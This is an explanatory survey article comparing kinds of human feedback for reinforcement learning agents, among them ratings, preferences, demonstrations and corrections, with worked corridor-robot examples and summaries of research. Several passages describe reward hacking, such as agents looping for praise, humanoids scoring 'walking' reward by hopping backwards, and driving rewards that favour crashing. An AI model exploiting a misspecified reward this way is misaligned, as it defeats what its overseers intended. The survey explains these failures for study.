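# Types of human feedback for learning agents: ratings, preferences, demonstrations, corrections, sketches and gaze compared

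## Agents, rewards and the signals people can send

Learning from human feedback is a family of methods for teaching a program or robot what to do when nobody can state the goal as a formula. Researchers call the learner an agent. It observes a situation, acts, and changes its behaviour through learning. Game-playing programs, household robots and language models that write replies are all agents. Much of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves by trial and error, using a number called the reward that marks how well each step went. People can write a rule for the reward in advance, or they can supply the information piece by piece by scoring what the agent does, choosing between two of its attempts, performing the task themselves, correcting or halting the agent, drawing the path it should follow, or letting an eye tracker record where they look.

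Asking people to choose between two attempts has become so common in training language models that many writers use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean only this. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it a very limited way for people to communicate and want the field to use more of the other types of feedback.

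### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot must cross a tiled corridor. At each moment it is in some state (here, the tile it stands on) and takes an action (a step in some direction). Its policy is the rule for choosing an action from what it has observed. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one crossing, and a segment is a short piece of a trajectory.

The person in charge wants the robot to get across quickly and stay off the wet floor. They count each step as −1 and a wet tile as a further −3. This rule is a reward function, which gives a number to each state and action. The sum of those numbers over a trajectory is the return.

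| Route | Steps | Wet tiles | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | −4 − 3 = −7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −10 |

So B is best, though A is shorter. How much the person minds the water decides the matter. If a wet tile cost only 1, A would return −5 and win; at a cost of exactly 2 the two routes would tie. C loses to B whatever the water costs, since it takes four more steps and avoids nothing that B doesn't avoid already. A robot that tossed a coin between A and B would average −6.5, and this average, the expected return, is what reinforcement learning tries to make as high as possible. (Many algorithms also count later rewards for less than earlier ones. The corridor does without that.)

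At the far end are two doors, only one of them correct, and a sign showing which. The robot can see the sign only from the start. When it reaches the doors, its camera shows the same picture in either case, so a policy that uses only the current picture has to guess. This is an example of partial observability, where the current observation lacks some of the information needed for a good decision and the agent must remember it. Yue, Liu and Stone (2024) give a robot with limited camera views as an ordinary real-world case in *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making through Demonstrations*. The returns in the table cover only the crossing, not the choice of door. A person can easily mark the wrong door as wrong, but the mark doesn't show that the right choice depends on remembering the sign.

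### Why designers struggle to write the reward down

The corridor's reward function takes one line, but a reward function for driving has to combine many goals into a single number. A good drive gets people where they are going soon, legally, without a collision, in reasonable comfort and without wasting fuel. Passengers, cyclists, manufacturers and regulators would weigh these goals differently. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, add that they found no research on how to measure whether a given weighting serves the people it affects. Much of a trip's value also comes only at the end, so designers are tempted to reward the car along the way for habits that usually accompany good driving.

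Knox and colleagues took ten published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and compared two trips under each paper's reward function. In one, the car stays parked, and in the other, it sets off and crashes halfway. Nine of the papers allowed the calculation, and in seven the trip that ended in a crash scored higher. This happens when a reward function rewards distance covered and penalizes collisions too lightly. They then calculated how often a car could crash before each reward function ranked driving below staying parked. Even the strictest of the nine still ranked driving higher at a crash rate about 2,000 times their rough estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. Real-world safety is the wrong standard for only one of the nine papers, which concerned a racing video game.

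Rewarding good habits can also go wrong. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step towards the doors, to help the robot learn. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1. A robot that shuffles forward and back gains 1 each time, so it can keep collecting reward for ever without reaching the doors. The reward no longer measures whether the robot crosses the corridor. Researchers call this reward hacking, but Knox and colleagues dislike the name because it implies that the agent is at fault, when it is correctly optimising a bad rule.

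A reward can also be right for every case its designer had in mind and wrong for a new one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this problem. A designer who had only ever seen the corridor dry might write "−1 per step", and if someone then spilled water there, the same rule would send the robot down route A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations the designer was thinking of.

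Language models can now write the code for reward functions, test it by training agents, and revise it, often with better results than human experts get. But a high reward still doesn't guarantee the behavior people wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares such methods on standard simulated tasks, scoring them with the hand-designed rewards that come with each benchmark. On the walking and crawling tasks of one humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, and both co-wrote the paper. The strongest evidence doesn't depend on their ratings. The researchers scripted one humanoid to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much "walking" reward as the trained policies. In another task, a robot trained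 to scratch a patient's arm scored well while at one point pressing with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

Some goals are personal. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* mentions how much dressing a household likes on its salad, which an engineer can't program into a robot at the factory.

### From feedback to behaviour

Once people send signals instead of writing a rule, there are two ways to turn the signals into behaviour.

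One way to use this feedback is to train the policy directly, without a separate model of what the person values. If the person drives the robot along route B, supervised learning can adjust the policy until it makes the same moves from the same tiles. If the person says B was better than A, the algorithm can raise the probability of B's actions relative to A's.

The other approach is to learn a reward model first. This is a reward function, usually a neural network, fitted to the feedback. The agent produces trajectories, the person rates or compares them, and the learner adjusts the model until its returns predict those judgements. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy with a high return according to the model. The cycle can repeat, with the person judging the improved agent's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey from 2026, describes the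 standard version for language models, which starts by imitating demonstrations, fits a reward model to pairwise preferences, and then optimises against it.

What the person does only partly determines how the agent uses the feedback. As Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLHF-Blender*, a correction can train the policy directly, as the action to take, or it can become a comparison in which the corrected trajectory is preferred to the original.

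*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists some practical gains from using a reward model between the human feedback and the policy. Engineers can test the reward model on its own before any agent relies on it. It can also score behaviour that no person has looked at, so a modest number of human judgements can support a lot of practice. In the corridor, if someone moved the puddle onto route B, a model that had learned the penalties for steps and water could still rank the routes, while a policy that had learned only B's moves would walk into the puddle.

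There is a good argument against fitting a reward model first, since it contains nothing that wasn't already in the feedback and fitting it can only lose information. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that, for language models, training through a reward model and training directly on the feedback arrive at the same policy if the reward models and policies can express the same set of functions and the optimisation is exact. In practice, though, training through a reward model usually works better. After testing several explanations on a text-summarising task, they favour the explanation that, for many tasks, learning to recognise a good result is easier than learning to produce one. The reward model learns a simple rule, such as "be quick and stay dry", which is much shorter than a list of moves for every tile. Reinforcement learning then has to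 search only among policies that are best under some simple rule.

Their evidence comes from language models, which can generate thousands of attempts at no risk to anyone. Trial and error on a physical robot takes time and breaks parts, so direct training remains appealing there. A reward model is also only an estimate. If it scores some behaviour too highly, an agent that optimises hard enough will find and exploit the error, which is again reward hacking.

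### Six channels

Each kind of signal from person to agent is a feedback channel. With ratings, the person watches the robot and scores a step or a whole crossing. With preferences, they see two crossings, such as A and B, and say which was better. In a demonstration, they steer the robot along B themselves while it records the situations and actions. In a correction, they push the robot aside when it heads for the puddle. A stop halts the robot without showing what it should have done. A trajectory sketch is a rough line around the puddle, drawn on a camera image. Gaze requires nothing extra from the person, because an eye tracker records where they look, such as a glance at the wet tile before they turn.

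| Channel | What the person sees | What the person gives | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The agent's behaviour | A number, or a plus or minus | Judges |
| Preferences | Two trajectories or segments | A choice of the better one | Judges |
| Demonstrations | The task itself | A complete performance | Instructs |
| Corrections and stops | The agent at work, or what it has just done | A changed action or movement; for a stop, only a halt | Corrections instruct, stops judge |
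| Trajectory sketches | Usually a camera image of the scene | A rough path | Instructs |
| Eye gaze | The scene, while doing or watching the task | The places they look at | Describes, usually without meaning to |

The middle columns follow *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), which sorts methods by what the trainer observes and what the agent receives. The last column, the person's intent, adapts one of the nine dimensions in Metz and colleagues' 2024 classification. A person evaluates by assessing how well the agent is doing, instructs by conveying a behaviour or outcome they want, and describes by adding information that supports other feedback, such as the rule that wet floors are out of bounds.

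Two entries need defending. Metz and colleagues file gaze under no intent at all, since people seldom look at things in order to teach. But the learner still receives something descriptive, namely which parts of the scene mattered, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, treat gaze as guidance for that reason. Drawn paths have no row in Metz and colleagues' table of established types. They convey a behaviour the person wants, which makes them instruction. (The "policy sketches" in Zhang and colleagues' survey are something else: lists of named subtasks, with nothing drawn.)

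Judging takes less skill than instructing. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sports coach, who can improve an athlete without being able to match the performance. But a judge can react only to what the agent has actually tried. If the robot has so far taken only routes A and C, and the person correctly rates A above C, the robot settles on A, the wet route. Honest ratings of those two routes can't reveal that B exists, so the robot has to find it by chance or somebody has to show it. Description alone tells the robot even less. A glance at the puddle marks the wet tile as important but doesn't show whether the robot should avoid it or aim for it.

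### What to ask of a signal

For any channel, we first need to settle what one signal means. A thumbs-down as the robot reaches the far side might refer to the last step, the puddle three steps back or the whole route. A preference for B over A indicates that B's return is higher, but not by how much.

The learner must also make assumptions about the person, because the same signal can be interpreted in different ways. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three algorithms that interpret the same approving or disapproving button presses differently. TAMER learns to predict the person's approval and picks the action with the highest prediction. Advise treats each press as a label marking the action right or wrong. COACH treats it as a comparison with the agent's current behavior. These interpretations diverge once a trainer stops praising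 something the agent now does reliably. Other types of feedback require other assumptions, such as that a demonstrator is good at the task or that a person holding a stop button consents if they don't press it.

A feedback channel can fail when its assumption is false or when the person cannot see what matters. With the scratching robot, for example, force doesn't show on video. On that set of assistive tasks, human ratings of whether the robot had done the job correlated with the benchmark's scores at only 0.36, compared with 0.78 on simpler table-top tasks where success is easy to see. Similarly, in the corridor example, if the camera angle hides the puddle, even a careful and honest person who watches all three crossings will rate route A the best.

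## Scalar rewards and ratings

Scalar feedback is feedback from a person that comes down to a single number. In a simple case, the trainer watches the agent and presses one key for plus or another for minus, which is about as little information as a person can give. The agent can work out fairly easily which behaviour the press referred to. It also has to interpret what kind of quantity the press represents, and researchers still disagree about that. Zhang and colleagues list projects that read scalar feedback from gestures, facial expressions and even brain waves.

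### How TAMER learns from key presses

Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The agent keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much the trainer would approve of action a in state s. At every time step, it checks whether the trainer has pressed a key to give feedback and, if so, adjusts the model to reduce the error in its prediction. It then takes the available action with the highest predicted approval. Silence doesn't change the model, because a silent trainer may be satisfied or may not be watching.

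People react late, and this matters when the agent is fast. In Tetris, where the agents made less than one move per second, a press plainly belongs to the last move. In Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to build up speed for a hill and acts about every 0.15 seconds, so several actions go by before anyone can respond. Knox and Stone therefore spread each press over the recent past. They assume a probability distribution for the trainer's delay (for the car, an even spread between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds) and give each step a share of the credit equal to the probability that the trainer meant that step. If the corridor robot moved at the car's pace, and the trainer pressed minus just as a step ended, the shares would be:

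| Step | Time before the press | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 |
| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.375 |

The learner adds up its predictions for these steps, weighted by their shares, compares the sum with the value of the press, and corrects the model in the same proportions. A single press inevitably assigns some blame to steps the trainer wasn't reacting to. Over many presses these errors mostly average out, because the step into the puddle gets a negative rating whichever way the robot reached it.

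Knox and Stone found that an agent that always takes the action with the highest predicted approval usually doesn't get stuck, because a trainer who keeps punishing an action eventually pushes its predicted approval below that of another action, which the agent then tries. In the corridor, a few minuses for stepping into the water would make the robot step sideways, and it could discover route B without anyone showing it. The trainer must recognise the sideways step as a good one when it happens.

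The main benefit of human approval in both Tetris and Mountain Car was faster early learning. Nine people trained Tetris agents and nineteen trained Mountain Car agents, all without knowing anything about the algorithm. After two practice runs, the Tetris trainers had their agents clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. An earlier program that also learned a scoring function took 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that search directly for a good policy clear hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, the human-trained agents did better than a well-tuned reinforcement learning algorithm for the first five episodes and about as well after that.

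The original model was linear, a weighted sum of features that the designers had picked, and such a model can't cope with raw images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, swapped it for a deep neural network and tried it on the Atari game Bowling, where the state consists of the two latest screens, or 51,200 numbers. Fifteen minutes of key presses can't train a network of that size from scratch. They first trained part of it, on screens from random play and with no human involved, to compress each state into 100 numbers, and let the feedback train only a small network on top. They also stored every press and reused it. The model updated every ten time steps although a press came only about every 25. Finally, they changed what the model has to match. Instead of comparing one weighted sum with the press, Deep TAMER compares each recent step separately:

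loss = w · (Ĥ(s, a) − h)²

Here h is the press and w is the probability that the trainer meant this step.

The assumed delay mattered a good deal. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall before they judged a throw, so their presses came two to four seconds after the actions they were judging. A delay curve from the original TAMER work, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds, gives less than 1% of the credit to actions more than two seconds old. Warnell and colleagues preferred an even spread from 0.2 to 4 seconds, which gives those actions about half the credit, and it trained agents that bowled better. With it, all nine trainers got an agent to play the game within 15 minutes, and six got one that bowled better than they did. Bowling is an easy test, though, because it has four actions, few decisions per ball and a result that everyone can see.

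### Why approval differs from an ordinary reward

Several early systems treated approval as a number and gave it to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as the reward. One that Zhang and colleagues describe counted a plus as 0.5, a minus as −0.5 and silence as zero, and it learned useful behaviour as long as the trainer was consistent. But when praise is added up over time, it can reward an agent for going in circles, as the designer's bonus for steps towards the doors did.

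If the puddle is on the first tile straight ahead of the robot, route B goes sideways, forward twice, back into line beyond the puddle, and forward twice more to the doors. The trainer gives +1 for each of these six steps, −1 for stepping into the water or back along the dry route, and 0 for climbing out of the water. This feedback is sensible and well meant, but the robot can earn more by walking in a loop than by reaching the doors. Walking route B earns 6, and then the crossing ends and the robot earns nothing more. After four steps, though, the robot has earned 4 and is just beyond the puddle. It can turn round, step into the water (−1) and climb out at the start (0), which makes 3 for the lap. Two laps earn as much as reaching the doors, three earn more, and there is no limit to the number of laps.

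Discounting later rewards can break the loop. Designers multiply a reward by a discount factor once for each step before it arrives, so with a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its value.

| Discount factor | Route B to the doors | Circling for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.29 | 2.94 |
| 0.9 | 4.69 | 5.94 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 6 | No limit |

A robot with a discount factor of 0.75 goes to the doors, and one with 0.9 goes round the puddle. Both values are realistic. Knox and Stone (2015) reviewed earlier systems in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* and found a pattern nobody had pointed out before, which was that most had used factors between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas engineers who write the reward in code rarely go below 0.9. TAMER uses the lowest possible factor, 0, since it considers only approval for the next step. The reasoning is that a trainer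 who gives a minus for stepping towards the water has already considered what would follow, so an agent that also adds up future approval counts the future twice.

People do give feedback that adds up to a net reward for going in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to help train cartoon dogs to reach a house by a path without entering the garden. Each person saw 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible move, and responded to each step on a slider from −1 (a mild shock) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to +1 (some treats). The responses for a six-step lap up the path and back through the garden added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. Most of them also said, when asked, that a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all, so they could have seen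 that their feedback rewarded the lap.

Knox and Stone trace the loops to a bias towards praise, which they had observed among trainers, but the dog experiment complicates that explanation. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer analysis of the same data, reports that the average answer over all moves was −0.03, almost exactly neutral. The loops came from the pattern of feedback. People praised right moves and scolded wrong ones, as if to say "yes" and "no", without expecting the dog to circle the garden for more praise. A second large group praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a dog could keep collecting praise from them by pacing up and down. The result was the same whether the slider offered treats and shocks or only words.

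A discount factor of 0 removes the loops, but the trainer then has to judge every step, and the model learns a rating for each move without learning the goal. If the puddle moves, much of the training no longer applies. For simple tasks, Knox and Stone found that never letting the task end also avoids the loops. If someone carries the robot back to the start whenever it reaches the doors, repeating route B earns 6 every six steps, compared with 3 for the lap through the water, so even a far-sighted agent prefers to cross. They successfully trained agents with far-sighted objectives this way. But the bias towards praise caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mainly for states near its current position, which is closer to how an agent would have to learn in a large, messy environment.

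### Judging against the agent's current skill

TAMER also assumes that the trainer's standard stays fixed. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers expect more as the agent improves, but they had not tested this. Zhang and colleagues report that MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) later found that people praise an agent when it does slightly better than usual and stop once the improvement becomes routine. In reinforcement learning terms, such feedback resembles an advantage, which is the expected return of an action minus the average return of the agent's current behavior from that state.

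In the corridor example, a robot that tosses a coin between routes A and B averages a return of −6.5, so B (−6) has an advantage of +0.5 and A (−7) has −0.5. Once the robot always takes B, its average rises to −6, and the advantages fall to 0 for B and −1 for A. A trainer who judges by improvement therefore stops praising B and criticizes A more, even though the return of each route is the same as before.

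This kind of trainer can mislead TAMER. Early on, a robot that knows only A and C averages −8.5, so A, the wet route, has an advantage of +1.5 and the trainer praises it strongly. Later the robot finds B and takes it regularly, and the trainer praises B less and less. The model has learned from the earlier praise for A, so it now predicts more approval for A than for B. The robot returns to A until the trainer's negative feedback makes it leave again.

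MacGlashan and colleagues built a method called COACH (convergent actor-critic by humans) around the advantage reading. (A different method with the same name learns from corrections.) In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, an "actor" chooses the actions and a "critic" estimates how much better than average each one was. COACH puts the person in the critic's place. When the trainer gives feedback f on action a in state s, the learner changes the policy's parameters by

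step size × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy assigns to a, and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. A plus makes the action more likely, a minus makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy alone. No stock of old praise builds up, so a trainer can safely stop rewarding what the robot already does well.

In a second experiment, Ho, Littman and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days, with the dog's progress scripted in advance. People's estimates of its skill correlated at 0.93 with the true level. Praise for correct steps fell as the dog improved, which counts against a fixed standard. But it stayed positive on the sixth and seventh days, when the dog was performing perfectly and the advantage of a correct step was zero. On the last day the dog walked the profitable lap through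 the garden, and 24 of the 37 still gave it more reward than punishment. Human feedback seems to lie somewhere between the two theories. The leftover praise does COACH little harm, since it only pushes the policy further towards what the dog does anyway. People who praise any step on the path are a bigger problem. If steps forward and back earn the same praise, their effects on the policy cancel out on average and the agent doesn't learn which direction to go. TAMER does no better with these trainers, since it predicts the same feedback for both steps.

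MacGlashan and colleagues also tested several algorithms on simulated feedback. They found that whether an algorithm converged depended heavily on whether the feedback matched what the algorithm assumed about it, so it is hard to name a best algorithm without knowing how the trainer gives feedback.

### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Policy shaping makes a more modest use of each press. The learner treats "right" and "wrong" as votes, cast by someone who is sometimes mistaken, on whether an action is a good one in a given state. Let C be the probability that any one vote is correct. If an action has r "right" votes and w "wrong" ones, a good action would produce those votes with probability proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ and a bad action with probability proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. With no prior opinion either way, only the difference Δ = r − w matters, and Bayes' rule gives the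 formula of the Advise algorithm:

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8 and two more "right" votes than "wrong" votes, the probability is 0.94. At C = 0.5 the trainer is guessing, so the formula always gives 0.5.

The agent can combine these probabilities with what it has learned on its own. Suppose the corridor robot has a coded reward of −1 per step, which ignores water, and has learned from it to go straight ahead with probability 0.7 and sideways with probability 0.3. The trainer has given a net two "right" votes for sideways and a net two "wrong" votes for straight ahead, so the vote probabilities are 0.94 for sideways and 0.06 for straight ahead. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action and rescaling the results to add to 1 gives 0.87 for sideways. The robot will now usually go round the puddle, even with the same reward function.

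Because the votes never enter a long-run sum, they can't lead the agent to repeat a loop just to collect reward. However, the formula treats every vote as independent, but real mistakes tend to repeat. If the camera angle hides the puddle and the trainer approves going straight ahead five times, the formula puts the probability that this is a good action at 99.9%. The votes also don't show how good or bad an action is, so a small misstep and a disaster get the same minus.

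All of these methods must also interpret silence, when a trainer gives no feedback. Zhang and colleagues report that some trainers mostly reward and ignore mistakes, others mostly punish, and some hardly respond. Silence therefore means "wrong" when it comes from the first kind of trainer and "right" when it comes from the second. Cederborg and colleagues, working with policy shaping, could change what silence meant by changing the instructions, and their agents did well only if they interpreted it to match. In a pilot with 16 students, described in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Knox, Taylor and Stone told trainers that silence meant neutral and that faster pressing meant stronger feedback. Partway through, they began asking trainers to give feedback often, and the agents trained by feedback improved. The groups were small and the researchers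 ran no significance tests, but feedback depends enough on the instructions that they need careful wording.

### Rating a whole segment

Judging in real time is tiring, and some qualities, such as smoothness, belong to a stretch of behaviour more than to any single step. People can instead rate a recorded segment, say from one to five stars, which removes the delay problem. The learner then fits a reward model to the ratings, and the main difficulty becomes working out what each rating means.

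The simplest approach is regression, which adjusts the reward model until the return is as close as possible to the number of stars. This assumes that going from one star to two is the same improvement as going from four to five, and that four stars from one person equals four from another.

The dog experiments give some reason to doubt this. People had a continuous slider, but 79% of their answers fell within 0.05 of one of its five labelled points, so they effectively used it as a five-step scale. The steps may also have been unequal. The instructions called the scale balanced, and on it two scoldings and two praises add up to zero, as do one shock and two praises. Yet 25 of the 39 people thought a dog would prefer the first sequence to nothing, and only 16 thought so of the second.

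An ordinal model keeps only the order of the ratings. It places cutpoints along the scale of returns and learns their positions from the data together with the reward. For a return R and a cutpoint cₖ at the top of category k,

P(rating is k or lower) = σ(cₖ − R)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. With the categories "poor", "fair" and "good" and cutpoints at −8.5 and −6.5, the corridor routes come out like this:

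| Route | Return | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | −6 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| A | −7 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| C | −10 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The gap between "poor" and "fair" can now be wider or narrower than the gap between "fair" and "good", depending on the ratings. The model can also account for a strict rater. Someone whose cutpoints are both one unit higher would call B "good" with probability 0.38, the same probability that the first rater calls A "good". Regression on the pooled ratings would treat the strict rater's B and the lenient rater's A as equally good crossings. With separate cutpoints for each person, the learner can tell a strict rater from a bad crossing, provided the two people have rated enough of the same crossings.

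Drift is the same problem within one person. Somebody who has seen only A and C may well call A "good", but call it "fair" an hour later after watching B, because their cutpoints have moved even though the reward hasn't changed. A model with fixed cutpoints will wrongly attribute the change in rating to a difference in behaviour. Designers can let the cutpoints shift over a session, or occasionally repeat an old segment to check whether its rating has changed.

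Adjusting the cutpoints cannot recover a distinction that the rater never made. If a lenient rater calls nearly everything "good", the learner may find out that this person's "good" starts low, but the ratings don't help it distinguish the best crossings from the merely acceptable ones. A scale also can't show which of two segments in the same category is better.

### Progress, no change, regress

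Recent robotics work has moved away from fine scales. Folding a towel takes a robot minutes, and an annotator asked whether a given frame is 43% or 47% of the way to a folded towel is more or less guessing. *ARM* (Advantage Reward Modeling; Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead has annotators compare two moments in a recording and mark whether the later one shows progress (+1), no real change (0) or a step backwards (−1).

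A neural network learns to predict these labels from recent camera images, the robot's joint positions and the written instruction. A second output predicts whether the task is finished. The system assigns the finished towel a progress value of 1, then works backwards through the predicted changes to reconstruct a progress curve for the whole recording. It then trains the policy to imitate the recordings, giving more weight to stretches where progress rose quickly and little or none to those where it fell. The "advantage" here compares one moment with an earlier one, whereas in COACH it compares an action with what the agent usually does.

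The researchers tested this on 972 recordings of a two-armed robot pulling a towel from a pile, folding it and putting it in a box. Plain imitation of all the recordings succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the recordings with a reward model based on subtasks raised this to 78.5%. Using a reward model trained on the three-way labels instead, with the same weighting method, raised it to 92.3%, and a new weighting method raised it to 99.4%. The increase from 78.5% to 92.3% is the evidence for the labels, although the network trained on them also had a new design.

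Five annotators also compared the labelling methods. In an eight-hour shift, a person labelled 250 samples with three-way labels and 100 with the older method, which required marking the exact times at which each subtask in a video began and ended. The comparison did not include star ratings or a numerical scale, even though the paper's main complaint is that people give numerical progress scores inconsistently.

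Three labels also don't measure the size of a change. If a towel takes ten intervals to fold and falls open in one, the labels add up to +9 even though the towel is back where it started. An agent rewarded with that sum would learn to fold and drop the towel repeatedly, the same kind of exploit as in the puddle example. Mao and colleagues avoid this largely because their robot imitates the better parts of existing recordings, so it has no opportunity to earn reward by dropping towels.

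## Preferences between two behaviours

A person who watches two routes side by side only has to say which is better. They don't have to decide what three stars means, as they would when rating a single route, so it doesn't matter whether they are strict or lenient. The learner must then turn many such choices into a reward function, which most methods do with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

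### The Bradley–Terry model

The model assumes that a person's choice depends on the difference between the two returns, and that people sometimes choose the worse option:

P(B preferred to A) = σ(β × (R(B) − R(A)))

Here R is the return, σ is the function from the ordinal model that turns any number into a probability, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the person favours the option with the higher return. Route B has a return of −6 and route A has a return of −7, so the difference is 1. With β = 1, the person picks B about 73% of the time.

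| β | Picks B over A (difference 1) | Picks B over C (difference 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 73% |
| 1 | 73% | 98% |
| 4 | 98% | almost 100% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost never pick the worse route. Doubling β has the same effect on the predictions as doubling every reward, so many systems fix β at 1 and learn the scale of the rewards during training.

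To fit the reward model, the learner minimises the sum of this loss over all the answers:

loss = −log P(the option the person chose)

If the model gives B a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks B and 1.31 when they pick A. Training on each answer raises the predicted return of the chosen route and lowers that of the other, with larger changes for an answer the model considered less likely. These changes cancel out when 73 of every 100 answers favour B.

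A single answer gives much less information. Suppose the robot knows that each step has a penalty of 1 but doesn't know the penalty w for a wet tile. B's total penalty is w − 2 lower than A's, so the answer "B" suggests that w is more than 2, but not whether it is 3 or 30.

The size of w matters once the robot has to take a risk. Suppose the puddle is there on only half of all mornings, and the robot must choose a route before it can look. If the penalty for a wet tile is 3, the short route averages −5.5, which is better than B's −6. If the penalty is 30, the short route averages −19, which is much worse. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make the same general point in *ResponseRank*, that an agent facing uncertain outcomes needs to know how strongly people prefer one outcome to another.

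Repeated answers can reveal the size of the difference only because people are inconsistent. If 73% of answers favour B and β is known to be 1, the difference must be 1. A perfectly reliable person would pick B every time whether the difference was 1 or 28, so their answers would not reveal its size.

### Asking, fitting, training and asking again

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this model to train neural networks on tasks much harder than earlier work had attempted. Three processes run at the same time in their system:

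1. The agent practises against the current reward model.
2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. The person chooses one, calls them equally good, or says that they can't compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the answers so far. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

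They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. If someone accidentally picks the worse of two behaviours whose returns differ by 28, the plain formula gives a loss of 28, and that one answer can distort the reward model. The 10% assumption reduces the loss to about 3.

With 700 human answers per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 answers per game, they learned a good deal on most of seven Atari games, but never got past the first level of Qbert. In the racing game Enduro they beat the standard algorithm they were compared with, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. The contractors took three to five seconds over a typical question, so answering all the questions for a task took between 30 minutes and five hours.

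Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had written a reward. This took 900 answers and less than an hour, but the researchers gave the answers themselves. The robotics results with human answers come from a single run per task.

The agent needs new comparisons throughout training. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" reports that when all the comparisons were collected at the start, the reward model was trained only on the agent's early behaviour. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so its rallies went on endlessly.

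To compare ratings with preferences, the researchers also trained the reward model on the exact true return of each clip, as if a perfect rater had scored it, instead of on comparisons. On the robotics tasks, the model still learned much better from comparisons, probably because the returns varied so much in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither form was consistently better.

### Preferences in current training

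For language models, the two behaviours are usually two replies to the same prompt. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes the same Bradley–Terry loss, but notes that the data is noisy and that the judge is often another language model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists other signals developers can choose: rewards that a program can check, which are common in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, in which a model marks a reply against written criteria.

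*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared preferences with rubrics on 30 legal tasks. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write work at three levels of quality, and practising lawyers judged it both ways. The lawyers' preferences had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores, and took less than half the time. The gap was smaller for single judgements, where preferences matched the intended order 67% of the time and rubric scores 54%. These results depend on the prompts having produced the intended differences in quality. The paper also cites research in which language models learned to follow instructions better when trained with rubrics than with preference-based reward models.

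*CHOP* (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.1 million comparisons of paths for a robot moving among people and obstacles. For each camera image, annotators compared the path the robot had taken with three alternatives drawn on the same image. Annotators could therefore judge paths the robot had never tried.

Seneviratne and colleagues used the answers to train a policy in two ways. Imitating the winning path raised a four-legged robot's success rate by 28.9 percentage points in real-world tests. Training against a reward model fitted to all the comparisons raised the rate by 35.6 points and reduced collisions and interventions by 80%, compared with 46% for imitation. The reward model probably helped because it was also trained on the rankings among the losing paths, which imitation doesn't use.

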